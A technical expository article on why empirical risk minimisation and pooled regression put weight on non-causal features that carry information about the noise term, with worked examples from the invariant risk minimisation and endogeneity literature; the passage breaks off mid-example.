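# How empirical risk minimisation absorbs spurious correlations when the noise is correlated with non-causal features

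## The setting: causes, other inputs and the noise term

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to fit a predictive model to data. Given examples that each pair a set of inputs X with a target Y, ERM searches a family of predictors for the one with the lowest average loss on those examples. The loss is a chosen function that measures how far a prediction is from the target. Least-squares regression is ERM with squared error as the loss. Training a neural network to classify photographs is usually ERM too, with a different loss and a far larger family of predictors. With squared error, enough data and a flexible enough family, the fitted predictor approaches E[Y | X], the average target among cases with the same inputs.

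Empirical risk minimisation does not distinguish inputs that cause the target from inputs that are only correlated with it. It gives weight to any input that lowers the average loss. This is harmless while new data resemble the training data, but it can be very harmful when they don't. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by relying on the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

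Such failures can arise because the direct causes of a target rarely determine it completely. An input that is not a direct cause may carry information about the part they leave undetermined. ERM then puts weight on that input because doing so lowers the training loss, so the predictor depends on a relation that may change. Here, a causal feature is an input that is a direct cause of the target, and a non-causal feature is any other input, however it is linked to the target.

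### Environments, equations and interventions

An environment is a source or condition of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and target, such as a single hospital, country or laboratory protocol. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) let the inputs have any distribution in each environment and assume only that the target depends on its causes in the same way across environments. Pooled regression merges the data from all training environments and runs a single least-squares fit.

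Pooling is so routine that it can go unnoticed. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, derives from data collected from different writers under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that its makers shuffled the examples so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, which removed any information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

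We need a structural causal model to say which inputs are causes. This is a set of equations, each of which generates one variable from its direct causes and an independent random disturbance. Each equation has the causes on the right and the effect on the left, and no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. The running example, from Arjovsky and colleagues, has three equations, in which N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v.

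- X₁ ~ N(0, σ²)
- Y = X₁ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)
- X₂ = Y + η, with η ~ N(0, 1)

The task is to predict Y from X₁, a causal feature, and X₂, an effect of Y. This makes X₂ an anticausal feature, which is one kind of non-causal feature. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The same σ² sets the variance of both X₁ and ε, so the two rise together, while the disturbance η in the last equation has variance 1 in both environments.

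An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. It may fix a variable at a chosen value (a "do-intervention"), for instance by replacing the equation for X₂ with X₂ = 1,000,000, or it may only rescale or shift a disturbance. Each intervention yields a new environment. Interventions must be restricted, because if they changed the way Y responds to its causes, the old data would be no guide to the new environment. Peters and colleagues rule out interventions on Y. Arjovsky and colleagues allow them if the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, but let the variance around that average change within a finite range. Their running example relies on this allowance because its two training environments differ in that variance.

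With a set of possible environments in hand, one can judge a predictor f by its worst-case risk,

R_OOD(f) = max over all e of R_e(f),

where R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e, the maximum runs over every environment that valid interventions can produce, and OOD abbreviates "out of distribution". This is a harsh criterion. Since some environment sets X₂ to a million, and another to a billion, a predictor that gives X₂ any weight can incur an error as large as one likes. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, use a tamer version. They consider all distributions that preserve the target's average given its important variables, but they cap the mean square of every input and the leftover variance of the target, so the worst case remains finite. Either way the criterion differs from the average that ERM minimises. A user who expects more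 data of the same kind has little reason to care about it; a user who cannot tell what is coming may care about little else.

### What the causes leave unexplained

Write X_C for the causal features taken together. The causal predictor is the best predictor that uses them alone, which under squared error is E[Y | X_C]. The noise term is the rest:

ε = Y − E[Y | X_C].

In the running example, E[Y | X₁] is X₁, and the noise term is the ε in the equation for Y.

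The noise term can stand for many unlisted causes, although the word "noise" suggests something without a source. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) gives the example of explaining how much of some commodity each family buys. We list the factors that should influence all families alike: the commodity's price, other prices, family income and age. Two families with identical entries will still buy different amounts. Lengthening the list shrinks the discrepancies, but fairly soon we run out of factors that are common to all families and large enough to matter. What remains may depend on a great many things that vary between families and from year to year. Haavelmo gave this remainder a probability distribution and insisted that the distribution is as much a part of the theory as the systematic influences are.

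The noise therefore depends on which causes are listed as inputs. In the training environment where ε has variance 10, suppose that 6 of the 10 come from an unrecorded cause W, independent of X₁. Adding W to the inputs lowers the noise variance to 4, although the world has not changed. Some of the remaining 4 may come from other unrecorded causes, and some may be intrinsic, meaning that no measurement would remove it. Haavelmo describes decisions that remain uncertain even after every listed factor is fixed.

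The noise term also includes errors in the target. Haavelmo set measurement error aside in his example, but it often matters in machine learning because the people or programs that assign labels make mistakes. Colored MNIST, a test problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built, contains such mistakes by design. Images of the digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and images of 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The expected label for an image of a 7 is therefore 0.75. The noise term is +0.25 when the label stays the same and −0.75 when it is flipped, and you can't tell from the digit which happened.

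### Three strengths of "unrelated"

The mechanism depends on which variables the noise term ε is related to, and the literature uses three conditions of different strength. Let ε have mean zero.

"Uncorrelated" means that E[ε X_j] = 0 for each causal feature X_j. This rules out only linear relations between ε and X_j. If X₁ has a standard normal distribution and ε = X₁² − 1, their correlation is zero, yet X₁ determines ε exactly. A neural network would learn this relation, but a linear regression on X₁ would not.

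The noise ε is mean-independent of the causal features X_C when E[ε | X_C] = 0, meaning that it averages to zero whatever values those features take. No function of the causal features, linear or nonlinear, can therefore estimate ε with lower squared error than always predicting zero. The spread of the noise may still vary with the causal features.

Independent means that the whole distribution of ε is the same for every value of X_C. When ε has mean zero, independence implies mean-independence, which in turn implies zero correlation, but neither converse holds. In Colored MNIST, for example, the noise is mean-independent of X_C but not independent of it. The noise is +0.25 or −0.75 for an image of a 7, and −0.25 or +0.75 for an image of a 2. Its average is zero in both cases, but the two distributions are mirror images of each other.

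Writers do not always distinguish these conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Simultaneous Equation Estimation* equates independence of the disturbance from the explanatory variables with a zero expected product, which is only the weakest condition. The research papers do keep the conditions apart. Peters and colleagues assume that the noise is fully independent of the causal features and has the same distribution in all environments. Fan and colleagues assume mean-independence and note that their main results still hold under zero correlation, although the coefficients then describe only the best linear predictor on the important variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, also require only zero correlation. Mean-independence is the natural condition for least squares, and all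 three conditions hold in the running example, where ε is independent of X₁.

### The central assumption, and what would break it

The rest of the analysis assumes that the causal features do not predict the noise, so E[ε | X_C] = 0, but that the full set of inputs may predict it, so E[ε | X] need not be zero. The causal features are fully informative when the other inputs add no information about the target once the causal features are known. In that case, E[ε | X] is also zero. If the other inputs do add information, the causal features are only partially informative, and ERM can reduce its error by using the other inputs as well.

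The first half of the assumption holds automatically if we define ε as Y minus its average given X_C, because ε then has an average of zero given X_C by construction. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, quotes an econometrician who argued in 1980 that zero covariances of this kind "generally reduce to mere definitions". He treats the remark as a symptom of a notation that cannot distinguish a causal equation from a regression. The substantive assumption is that E[Y | X_C], which we can estimate from data, coincides with the equation by which the causes produce Y.

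A hidden common cause of a causal feature and the target makes that claim false. Let H be a variable that nobody observes, and let

- X₁ = H + V
- Y = X₁ + H + U

where H, V and U are independent with variance 1. Raising X₁ by one unit from outside raises Y by one unit. But the part of Y that X₁ does not produce is H + U, and H is also inside X₁, so the two are correlated. A regression of Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1 + Cov(X₁, H)/Var(X₁) = 1.5, half as large again as the true effect. The slope does not even stay at 1.5. In an environment where V has variance 4 it falls to 1.2. So a predictor that uses nothing except a genuine cause now varies from place to place, and the contrast between steady causal features and unsteady others has gone.

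Peters and colleagues say that regression is inconsistent in this situation, so it misses the causal coefficients however much data one has. To address this, they drop the assumption that the noise is independent of the causes and require only that Y minus its causal part have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues include a hidden variable that affects the causes, the target and its effects in some of their simulations, and describe it as a form of misspecification. How often real problems are free of such variables is an empirical question that no condition on the observed data from one environment can settle. A hidden cause that Y shares only with a non-causal feature is far less troublesome, because it leaves the relation between X₁ and Y intact and only makes the other input informative about ε.

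### From simultaneous equations to "absorbing spurious correlations"

Econometricians worried about correlated noise long before machine learning existed. In an experiment the investigator chooses the values of the explanatory variables, so they have no way of tracking the disturbance. An economist has to take the values that economic life happens to produce. Haavelmo's paper on the problem, *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*, appeared in the January issue of the Econometric Society's *Econometrica* (1943). Pearl presents its core as two equations in which each variable influences the other:

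- y = ax + ε₁
- x = by + ε₂

Solving the two equations for x gives x = (bε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − ab). x depends on ε₁, the disturbance in the first equation, because a shock to y feeds back into x through b. The expected value of y given x is therefore not ax, and the regression slope is not a. Haavelmo used a planning problem to explain what a could then mean. If the government holds income at a fixed level, one equation of the model changes and the others stay the same. Pearl regards this method of changing a single equation as the origin of every current formalism for interventions, including the do-operator.

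Econometricians call an explanatory variable endogenous when it is correlated with the noise term and exogenous when it is not. In Haavelmo's system the cause itself is endogenous, which is the harder case just discussed. Here the causes are exogenous but a non-causal input is endogenous, a case that became prominent when statisticians began to fit models with thousands of inputs.

Fan and Liao (2014), in *Endogeneity in high dimensions*, borrowed the econometric vocabulary for this purpose. Selection bias, measurement error and omitted variables can all make an input endogenous, and Fan and Liao add that when there are very many inputs, some are likely to be endogenous. A genomics study, for example, may record the expression of tens of thousands of genes alongside a clinical outcome. The standard theory assumes that every one of these inputs is uncorrelated with the noise, which is unlikely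 to hold for all of them. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) likewise calls this requirement "too restrictive" and proposes a weaker one, that the noise averages zero given the important variables. This is the first half of the central assumption.

Fan and Liao proved that penalised least squares, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, fails when a single input is endogenous, even if that input is unimportant. With a fixed number of important variables, either the estimates of their coefficients don't converge to the true values or the method doesn't reliably eliminate the unimportant inputs, even with unlimited data. They also ran a simulation with 200 observations and 50 inputs, of which 5 mattered and were independent of the noise. At the lightest penalty, the method kept an average of about 38 of the 45 irrelevant inputs. The heaviest penalty reduced that number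 to below 3 but also removed more than one of the 5 inputs that mattered. The simulation illustrates the failure clearly but gives little indication of its usual size, because the design is extreme. The formula for the irrelevant inputs gives each of them a correlation of about 0.96 with the noise, so each is close to a direct measurement of the noise.

The step from one data set to several came with invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, which looks for sets of inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. Their assumption restricts the noise only in relation to the causal features and is silent about all other inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues carried the same assumption into machine learning. In the setting of their Theorem 9,

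Y = Z₁ · γ + ε, with ε independent of Z₁ and of mean zero, and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Here Z₁ contains the variables with a stable relation to the target, and γ contains their coefficients. Z₂ contains other variables, which may be correlated with Z₁ and with ε in any way. The model receives only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ produced by the matrix S, much as an image mixes animal and landscape in its pixels. The theorem requires that some linear operation can recover Z₁ from X. In the running example, S leaves the variables unchanged, so Z₁ is X₁ and Z₂ is X₂. The paper explains just before the theorem that a regression on all of X will use Z₂ because it gives extra information about ε, and so about Y. Just after the theorem, the paper describes the permitted correlations between noise and non-causal variables as leading ERM into "absorbing spurious correlations".

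That sentence is a remark on an assumption, and Theorem 9 does not prove it. The theorem gives conditions under which invariant risk minimisation, a training method that seeks features with the same best fit in every environment, finds a predictor that stays invariant in new environments. The paper refers back to its three-equation example for the claim about ERM. The setting also permits a correlation between Z₂ and ε without requiring one, and the remark does not apply when the two are uncorrelated.

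Gu and colleagues turn that last point into a definition. They call every variable outside the invariant set spurious and classify these variables by their pooled covariance with the noise, which is the average of E[ε X_j] over environments. A spurious variable is exogenously spurious if this covariance is zero and endogenously spurious otherwise. In their version of the cow and camel problem, body shape is the cause, background colour is endogenously spurious, and the temperature at the time of the photograph is exogenously spurious. Including the temperature makes the fit slightly less precise, but this effect fades as the sample grows. Including the background biases the fit, and more data of the same kind will not remove the bias.

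"Spurious" has a wider sense here than in Arjovsky and colleagues, since a variable can be spurious without predicting anything. Because the covariance with the noise is averaged over environments, an input whose covariance is +3 in one environment and −3 in another has a pooled covariance of zero. It therefore counts as exogenously spurious, although a regression inside either environment would use it. The covariances don't cancel for X₂ in the running example, because ε enters it with the same sign in both training environments.

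## How pooled regression puts weight on a non-causal feature

The pooled covariance between the inputs and the noise determines how a least-squares fit differs from the causal predictor and how much that difference reduces training error.

### The bias and the training gain

Collect all the inputs in a vector X. Suppose that the causal predictor is linear, and let β* hold its weights, with a zero for every non-causal feature, so that Y = β*ᵀX + ε. All averages below run over the pooled data, so each environment counts in proportion to its number of examples. Two of these averages settle the fit:

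- Σ, the average of XXᵀ, is a matrix that records how large each input is and how the inputs vary together.
- m, the average of Xε, is a vector with one entry per input.

The central assumption makes the entries of m zero for the causal features. The other entries can take any value.

Now consider some other set of weights β, and let δ = β − β* be its distance from the causal predictor. The new prediction error is Y − βᵀX = ε − δᵀX. Squaring it and averaging gives the training risk:

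R(β) = E[ε²] − 2δᵀm + δᵀΣδ.

The causal predictor itself has risk E[ε²]. Moving away from it brings a benefit of 2δᵀm, because the extra inputs cancel part of the noise, and a cost of δᵀΣδ, because they also add variation of their own. The benefit grows in proportion to the size of the move and the cost grows with its square. If m is not zero, a small enough move in the direction of m therefore always pays. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σδ = m, so the pooled fit is

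β_pool = β* + Σ⁻¹m,

and the training risk falls by mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

This assumes that Σ is invertible, meaning that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. If m has a non-zero entry, the gain is then positive, so the causal predictor does not minimise the training risk. Fan and colleagues give the same bias formula for a single environment and use the term "pooled linear spurious variable" for an input whose entry in m is non-zero.

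If we could observe ε, regressing it on X would give the coefficients Σ⁻¹m. Pooled regression therefore returns the causal predictor plus the best linear estimate of the noise. The gain divided by E[ε²] is the share of the noise variance that the inputs explain. This share measures reliance better than the weights do, because the weights depend on the units of the inputs. If we record X₂ in centimetres rather than metres, its weight shrinks by a factor of 100 but the gain stays the same.

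### The running example in numbers

In the running example X₁ and ε both have variance σ², and X₂ = X₁ + ε + η with η of variance 1. In the environment with σ² = 10, the average of X₁² is 10, the average of X₁X₂ is 10, the average of X₂² is 21, and the average of X₂ε is 10. For σ² = 20 the corresponding numbers are 20, 20, 41 and 20. With equal amounts of data from both, pooling gives

- Σ = [[15, 15], [15, 31]]
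- m = (0, 15)
- Σ⁻¹m = (−15/16, 15/16)

The causal predictor has weights (1, 0), while the pooled fit has weights (1/16, 15/16). The pooled fit lowers the training risk from 15 to 15 − 15 × 15/16 = 0.9375, so the inputs explain about 94% of the noise variance.

Giving X₂ a weight of 0.01 in the causal predictor lowers the risk by about 0.30, so an optimiser that started at the correct causal weights would immediately move away from them.

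The fit has also moved nearly all the weight from the cause to the effect, although X₁ has no correlation with the noise. It does so because X₂ contains X₁. To extract the information about ε, the regression has to subtract X₁ from X₂, which leaves X₂ − X₁ = ε + η, a measurement of the noise with an error of variance 1. The best linear estimate of ε from that measurement is 15/16 of it, since ε accounts for 15 of its 16 units of variance. Adding this estimate to the causal prediction gives

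X₁ + (15/16)(X₂ − X₁) = (1/16)X₁ + (15/16)X₂.

If the second input had been ε + η instead of X₂, the cause would have kept its full weight of 1, and the predictions and training risk would have been identical. How much weight a cause loses therefore depends on how the non-causal feature overlaps with it, and a large coefficient on the cause does not prove that the model makes no use of the noise.

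The effect, X₂, is far more useful to the fit than the cause. A regression on X₂ alone has a training risk of 30/31, or about 0.97, so dropping the cause barely raises the risk, while dropping the effect raises it to 15.

The weight on X₂ depends on how precisely X₂ measures the noise. If η has variance τ instead of 1, the weight becomes 15/(15 + τ). With τ = 15, the cause and the effect each get weight 1/2, and the risk is 7.5. The weight on the effect falls as τ grows but is never zero for finite τ, and at τ = 150 it is still 1/11.

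Arjovsky and colleagues give the weights for each environment separately, 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. These are (1/11, 10/11) for σ² = 10 and (1/21, 20/21) for σ² = 20. The pooled fit equals the fit for a single environment with σ² = 15. The relation of X₁ and X₂ to Y differs only slightly between the two environments, and training error alone gives no reason to treat that difference as a warning.

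### Inputs that help only in company

An input can receive weight even if its own entry in m is zero. Suppose a sensor measures Y with error η, so that X₂ = Y + η, and a technician records the error as a third input, X₃ = η. X₃ is uncorrelated with Y, X₁ and ε. But X₂ − X₃ equals Y, so pooled regression gives X₃ a weight of −1 and reaches a training risk of zero.

X₃ is exogenously spurious as Gu and colleagues define the term, and they describe such variables as adding variance but no bias. This is true when the only inputs are causal features and exogenously spurious variables, since every entry of m is then zero. It stops being true once an endogenous input is also present. Fan and colleagues allow for this when they say that least squares can reduce its error by using the linear spurious variables and other variables correlated with them. Checking each input's correlation with the noise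 can therefore miss inputs that the fit will use, so one has to judge a set of inputs together.

### Other losses and flexible models

The algebra so far concerns linear models and squared error, but the same comparison works without either restriction. Let X_C again be the causal features and X the full set of inputs. Under squared error the best predictor from X_C is E[Y | X_C], and the best predictor from everything is E[Y | X]. The difference between their risks is

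E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | X_C])²].

The causal predictor's error is the sum of Y − E[Y | X] and E[Y | X] − E[Y | X_C]. The first term averages to zero for any given inputs, and the second is a function of the inputs, so the two are uncorrelated and their mean squares add. Under the central assumption, the second term equals E[ε | X], so the gain is the mean square of the part of the noise that can be predicted from the inputs.

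Classifiers usually minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The lowest achievable log loss is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the inputs are known, which information theory calls conditional entropy and writes H(Y | X). Adding the non-causal features X_N to the causal ones lowers it by

H(Y | X_C) − H(Y | X_C, X_N) = I(Y; X_N | X_C),

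the conditional mutual information of Y and X_N given X_C. This quantity is never negative. It is zero only when X_N tells us nothing more about Y once we know the causes.

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped, so the digit alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. Suppose that every image also has a colour that agrees with the (possibly flipped) label 85% of the time, whatever the digit. Knowing both the digit and the colour reduces the uncertainty to 0.51 bits. When the two point to different labels, the colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore always follows the colour, which gives it 85% accuracy, compared with 75% from using the digit alone.

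A model that can fit curves and interactions can also use inputs that a linear regression cannot. Suppose that harvests fall short whenever rainfall is above or below normal, and that nobody recorded the rainfall. A river gauge downstream has no effect on the crop, but it reads high in wet years and low in dry ones. If wet and dry years are equally common and equally harmful, the gauge has zero correlation with the shortfall, and linear regression gives it no weight. A neural network can learn to predict a bad harvest from very high or very low readings. In the terms used earlier, E[ε X_j] is zero for the gauge but E[ε | X_j] is not.

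For a flexible model, the relevant condition is therefore that E[ε | X] differs from zero somewhere. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), which studies regression without assuming a functional form, calls this the "curse of endogeneity". Fan and colleagues suggest adding terms such as the square or cosine of each input to their linear procedure to detect some of this dependence. These terms are unnecessary if all variables in each environment are jointly normal, because zero correlation then implies independence.

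In the running example, a flexible model could improve only slightly on the linear fit. A neural network could use the sizes of X₁ and X₂ to partly infer which environment an example came from, and adjust how much weight it gives each feature accordingly. But even a model given the true environment would have an average risk of 0.931, compared with 0.9375 for the linear fit.

The bias has no upper limit. Fan and colleagues show that for any linear predictor that uses a non-causal feature, there is a distribution with the same causal relation for which that predictor is exactly E[Y | X]. The distribution may need large variances, but it satisfies all their assumptions. ERM trained on data from that distribution alone would learn that predictor, whatever its weights.

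### More data and ordinary penalties

The bias derived above remains even with unlimited data, because Σ and m are properties of the population. It therefore differs from overfitting, where a model learns relations that appear by chance in a small sample. The usual remedies for overfitting, more data and stronger regularisation, do not address this bias.

Fan and colleagues show that the distance between the pooled fit and the causal weights is at least the length of the vector m divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and at most that length divided by the smallest. In the running example the eigenvalues are 40 and 6, so the bounds are 0.375 and 2.5, and the actual distance is 1.33. More data of the same kind does not remove this bias. It only reduces the sampling error around the biased limit, which shrinks roughly as √(p/N), with p inputs and N pooled examples. With 100 examples the estimated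 weight on X₂ would typically fall within about 0.02 of 15/16, and with 10,000 within about 0.002.

Penalties discourage large weights on causal and non-causal features alike. The table shows how two common penalties affect the running example, along with two forms of worst-case training discussed below. Ridge regression adds 10 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds 10 times the sum of their absolute values.

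| Method | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Pooled training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Pooled regression | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Ridge | 0.206 | 0.656 | 2.49 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.806 | 1.77 |
| Worst case, no baselines | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.941 |
| Worst case, baselines equal to the variance of Y | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.950 |

The lasso removes the cause, X₁, before the effect, X₂. As the penalty grows from zero, the weight on X₂ stays at 15/16 while the weight on X₁ shrinks to zero, which it reaches at a penalty multiplier of 1.875. The weight on X₂ reaches zero only when the multiplier is 60, and the model then predicts zero for everything. Rescaling the two inputs to equal variance does not change this order. Ridge regression shifts some weight back to X₁, but the weight on X₂ stays at least twice as large at every penalty strength.

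Fan and Liao trace the failure of penalties to the slope of the loss at the true coefficients. They consider any sufficiently smooth loss with any of a broad class of penalties whose pull on the weights fades as the sample grows. For such a method to find the right variables and coefficients, the slope must tend to zero. For squared error the slope is −2m, and a fading penalty cannot offset a slope that does not fade, so m must be zero for every input. A penalty that stays strong can keep some weights at zero, but it distorts the others. In their simulation, the average error in the important coefficients rose from 0.145 at the lightest penalty to 1.417 at the heaviest.

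Bayesian variable selection has the same problem. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, analyse pooled regression with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. They prove that, as the data grow, the posterior probability of the true causal set becomes negligible relative to that of the full set of inputs. The prior favours small models, but the evidence for the extra inputs accumulates and eventually outweighs any fixed preference for fewer inputs.

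Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern in finite samples. Their main comparison uses 2 to 10 environments and 10 inputs, of which 2 cause Y and 8 depend on it. They counted how often each method recovered exactly the two causes. When they raised the sample from 50 to 200 per environment, the methods that compare environments improved substantially, while the pooled lasso and a pooled spike-and-slab method improved little. A method can fail this test while giving the extra inputs only small weights, but the noise information is strong in this design, so the formula above predicts large weights.

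### When the biases cancel

Pooling removes the bias if an input's covariances with the noise cancel across environments. Fan and colleagues construct an example in which X₁ and ε each have variance 0.5 and

X₂ = s·Y + η,

where η has variance 1 and s depends on the environment. The average of X₂ε is then 0.5s. With two environments of equal size, the pooled entry is zero exactly when the two values of s add up to zero.

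If s = 1 in one half of the data and s = −1 in the other, X₂ is Y plus noise in the first half and −Y plus noise in the second. A regression on the first half alone has weights (2/3, 1/3), and a regression on the second half alone has weights (2/3, −1/3). Each lowers the risk on its own half from 0.5 to 0.33. In the pooled data, the two correlations between X₂ and Y cancel, so the regression has weights (1, 0), which is the causal predictor.

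Cancellation needs an exact balance between environments. If we reverse the sign of Y in the second environment of the running example, the pooled m becomes (0, −5) instead of zero, because the environment with the larger noise contributes more. The fit is then about (0.94, −0.17), and its risk is 0.85 lower than the causal predictor's. Unequal sample sizes would also upset the balance. Zhang and colleagues have to assume there is no cancellation in order to prove their result about the pooled posterior. In one of their simulations, the third environment reverses the sign of every association between Y and the non-causal inputs. The first two environments share the original signs, so the third can offset only one of them, and the pooled method gained little as environments were added.

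Exact cancellation of the linear biases also protects only linear models, and a flexible model such as a neural network can still absorb the spurious correlation. Suppose that X₁ and ε have variance 10 in both halves, and that X₂ is Y + η in the first half and −Y + η in the second. Take an example with X₁ = 6 and X₂ = 9. If it came from the first half, ε + η is 3, which is unremarkable. If it came from the second half, where X₂ = −X₁ − ε + η, then ε − η is −15, which is very unlikely for a variable with variance 11. A flexible model can learn this inference from the pooled data without environment labels. It then treats the example as one from the first half, estimates ε at about 2.7 and predicts 8.7, whereas the causal predictor gives 6. For X₁ = 6 and X₂ = −9 it makes the same prediction, because the example now probably came from the second half. The model has learned to use the size of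 X₂ and take the sign from X₁.

### Reweighting and worst-case training

If the pooled average is the problem, it may seem natural to average differently. One option is to give some environments more weight. Another is to minimise the largest error over the training environments, so that no environment can suffer for the sake of the others. Arjovsky and colleagues write this second objective as

R_rob(f) = max over training environments e of (R_e(f) − r_e).

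The baselines r_e are constants that compensate for differences in difficulty between environments. If all are zero, the method minimises the largest error across the training environments. If r_e is the variance of Y in environment e, the method maximises the smallest amount of variance explained in any of them. The maximum covers only the training environments, so it differs from R_OOD, the worst case over all possible environments.

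Proposition 2 of their paper connects the two options. If the risks are differentiable and the problem satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker qualification conditions, which are standard technical requirements for constrained optimisation, then there are non-negative weights λ_e such that the minimiser of R_rob is a stationary point of the weighted average Σ_e λ_e R_e(f), where its slope is zero. The proof rewrites the problem as minimising a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment. The weights λ_e are the multipliers of these constraints. Environments where R_e(f) − r_e stays below M get zero weight, so worst-case training amounts to reweighting the environments that reach M.

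In the running example, no reweighting of the two environments can remove the weight on X₂. Every mixture gives the same fit as a single environment whose σ² is the weighted average of 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ is always between 10/11 and 20/21. Worst-case training without baselines concentrates on the noisier environment and gives X₂ a weight of 20/21, which is further from the causal predictor than the pooled fit. With the variance of Y as the baseline, worst-case training concentrates on the quieter environment and gives X₂ a weight of 10/11.

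By the proposition, robust training can do no better than the best weighted average of environments. A weighted average of environments has the causal predictor as its best linear fit exactly when the weighted average of their m vectors is zero. In the running example these vectors are (0, 10) and (0, 20), and no weighted average of 10 and 20 is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues' conclusion that robust learning and ERM "would never discover the desired invariance" is therefore true of their example, but it does not follow from the proposition alone.

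In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove a version of the correspondence for local minima, which matters for neural networks because their training rarely guarantees a global minimum. They also prove the converse, that any local minimum of a mixture's risk is a local minimum of the worst-case problem when each environment's baseline is set to the risk the predictor achieves there. Choosing baselines and choosing mixture weights are therefore two ways of specifying the same compromise.

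The correspondence is weaker when the risks are not convex. A worst-case solution may then be a stationary point of the mixture but not a minimum, and Słowik and Bottou give an example in which it is a maximum. They consider this unlikely for large neural networks, where the loss surface around the training path is almost flat apart from a few directions that curve upwards. They add that the efficient algorithms for worst-case training fail to find such solutions. They conclude that, in practice, using one of these algorithms differs little from minimising the average risk on a well-chosen mixture.

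Worst-case training is still useful when the aim is similar accuracy across groups that are present in the data. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which a majority and a minority group need different decision boundaries. With ordinary training, a linear classifier gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right. With worst-case training, it gets 83% and 82%. A non-causal feature that helps in every training environment is a different problem, because relying on it doesn't hurt accuracy in any of them.

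Reweighting can work if the bias has opposite signs in different training environments. In the example with Y plus noise in one half and −Y plus noise in the other, worst-case training finds the causal predictor, since any coefficient on X₂ that lowers the risk in one half raises it in the other. But this again depends on the two halves being balanced. With σ² = 10 in the first half and 20 in the second, the biases cancel if the halves are weighted 2/3 and 1/3. Worst-case training without baselines does not produce those weights, and gives X₂ a coefficient of about −0.17. It finds the causal predictor if the baselines are 10 and 20, the noise variances of the two environments. Setting those baselines requires knowing the causal predictor's risk in each environment, which is hardly easier than knowing the predictor itself.

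Using finer groups can also remove the correlation. Suppose someone sorts the photographs of cows and camels into four groups, by animal and by ground, and trains on equal numbers from each. Ground and animal are then independent in the training data. If the ground originally depended only on the animal, it now gives ERM no information about the label. Proposition 2 still applies, but the distributions in the mixture are different, and one of the possible mixtures has m = 0. However, somebody must identify the ground as the suspect feature and label it in every photograph before training.

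## Where a non-causal feature gets its information about the noise

The covariance between the inputs and the noise, which the algebra of pooled regression takes as given, can have several sources. *Modelling hospital outcome* adds simultaneity, as in Haavelmo's two equations, to the omitted variables, measurement error and selection bias already mentioned. For a non-causal feature, these sources correspond to four situations: the feature may be an effect of the target, share a hidden cause with it, be correlated with the noise because of how cases entered the data set, or stand in for a cause that is badly recorded in the data.

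Each situation has its own causal graph, in which an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Except in the selection example, every cause and disturbance is independent of the others and has mean zero and variance 1, which keeps the calculations comparable. "Risk" means the mean squared error with unlimited data.

### An effect of the target

X₁ → Y → X₂

The noise affects Y, so it also affects anything Y causes. If unrecorded bad weather ruins a harvest, the later price of grain carries information about the weather, even though the weather has no other connection with the price. In the running example, X₂ is the effect of Y. With σ² = 1, pooled regression gives X₁ and X₂ a weight of 1/2 each and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.5.

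To carry information about the noise, the non-causal feature has to be an effect of the target itself. If X₂ depended on X₁ alone, it would still be correlated with Y, but it would carry no information about ε, and empirical risk minimisation would give it no weight alongside X₁. In Colored MNIST, the colour carries information about the random label flips because it depends on the flipped label. If Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen the colour from the digit instead, it would have predicted the label fairly well but added no information beyond the digit's shape.

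### A hidden common cause

X₁ → Y ← H → X₂

- Y = X₁ + H + u
- X₂ = H + v

The river gauge in the earlier harvest example is a feature of this kind, with the unrecorded rainfall as H. In the linear version above, the noise is H + u, with variance 2. X₂ also has variance 2, and its covariance with the noise is 1, so it gets a weight of 1/2 and lowers the risk from 2 to 1.5. The cause, X₁, keeps its full weight of 1 because X₂ is unrelated to it. Recording H would lower the risk to 1 and make X₂ useless, so X₂ gives half the reduction in risk that H would.

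Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, call such a feature a proxy for an unobserved cause. They give the example of laboratory measurements that stand in for a patient's underlying physiological state. In their main illustration the proxy also depends on the observed cause, with a negative sign:

- Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y
- X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

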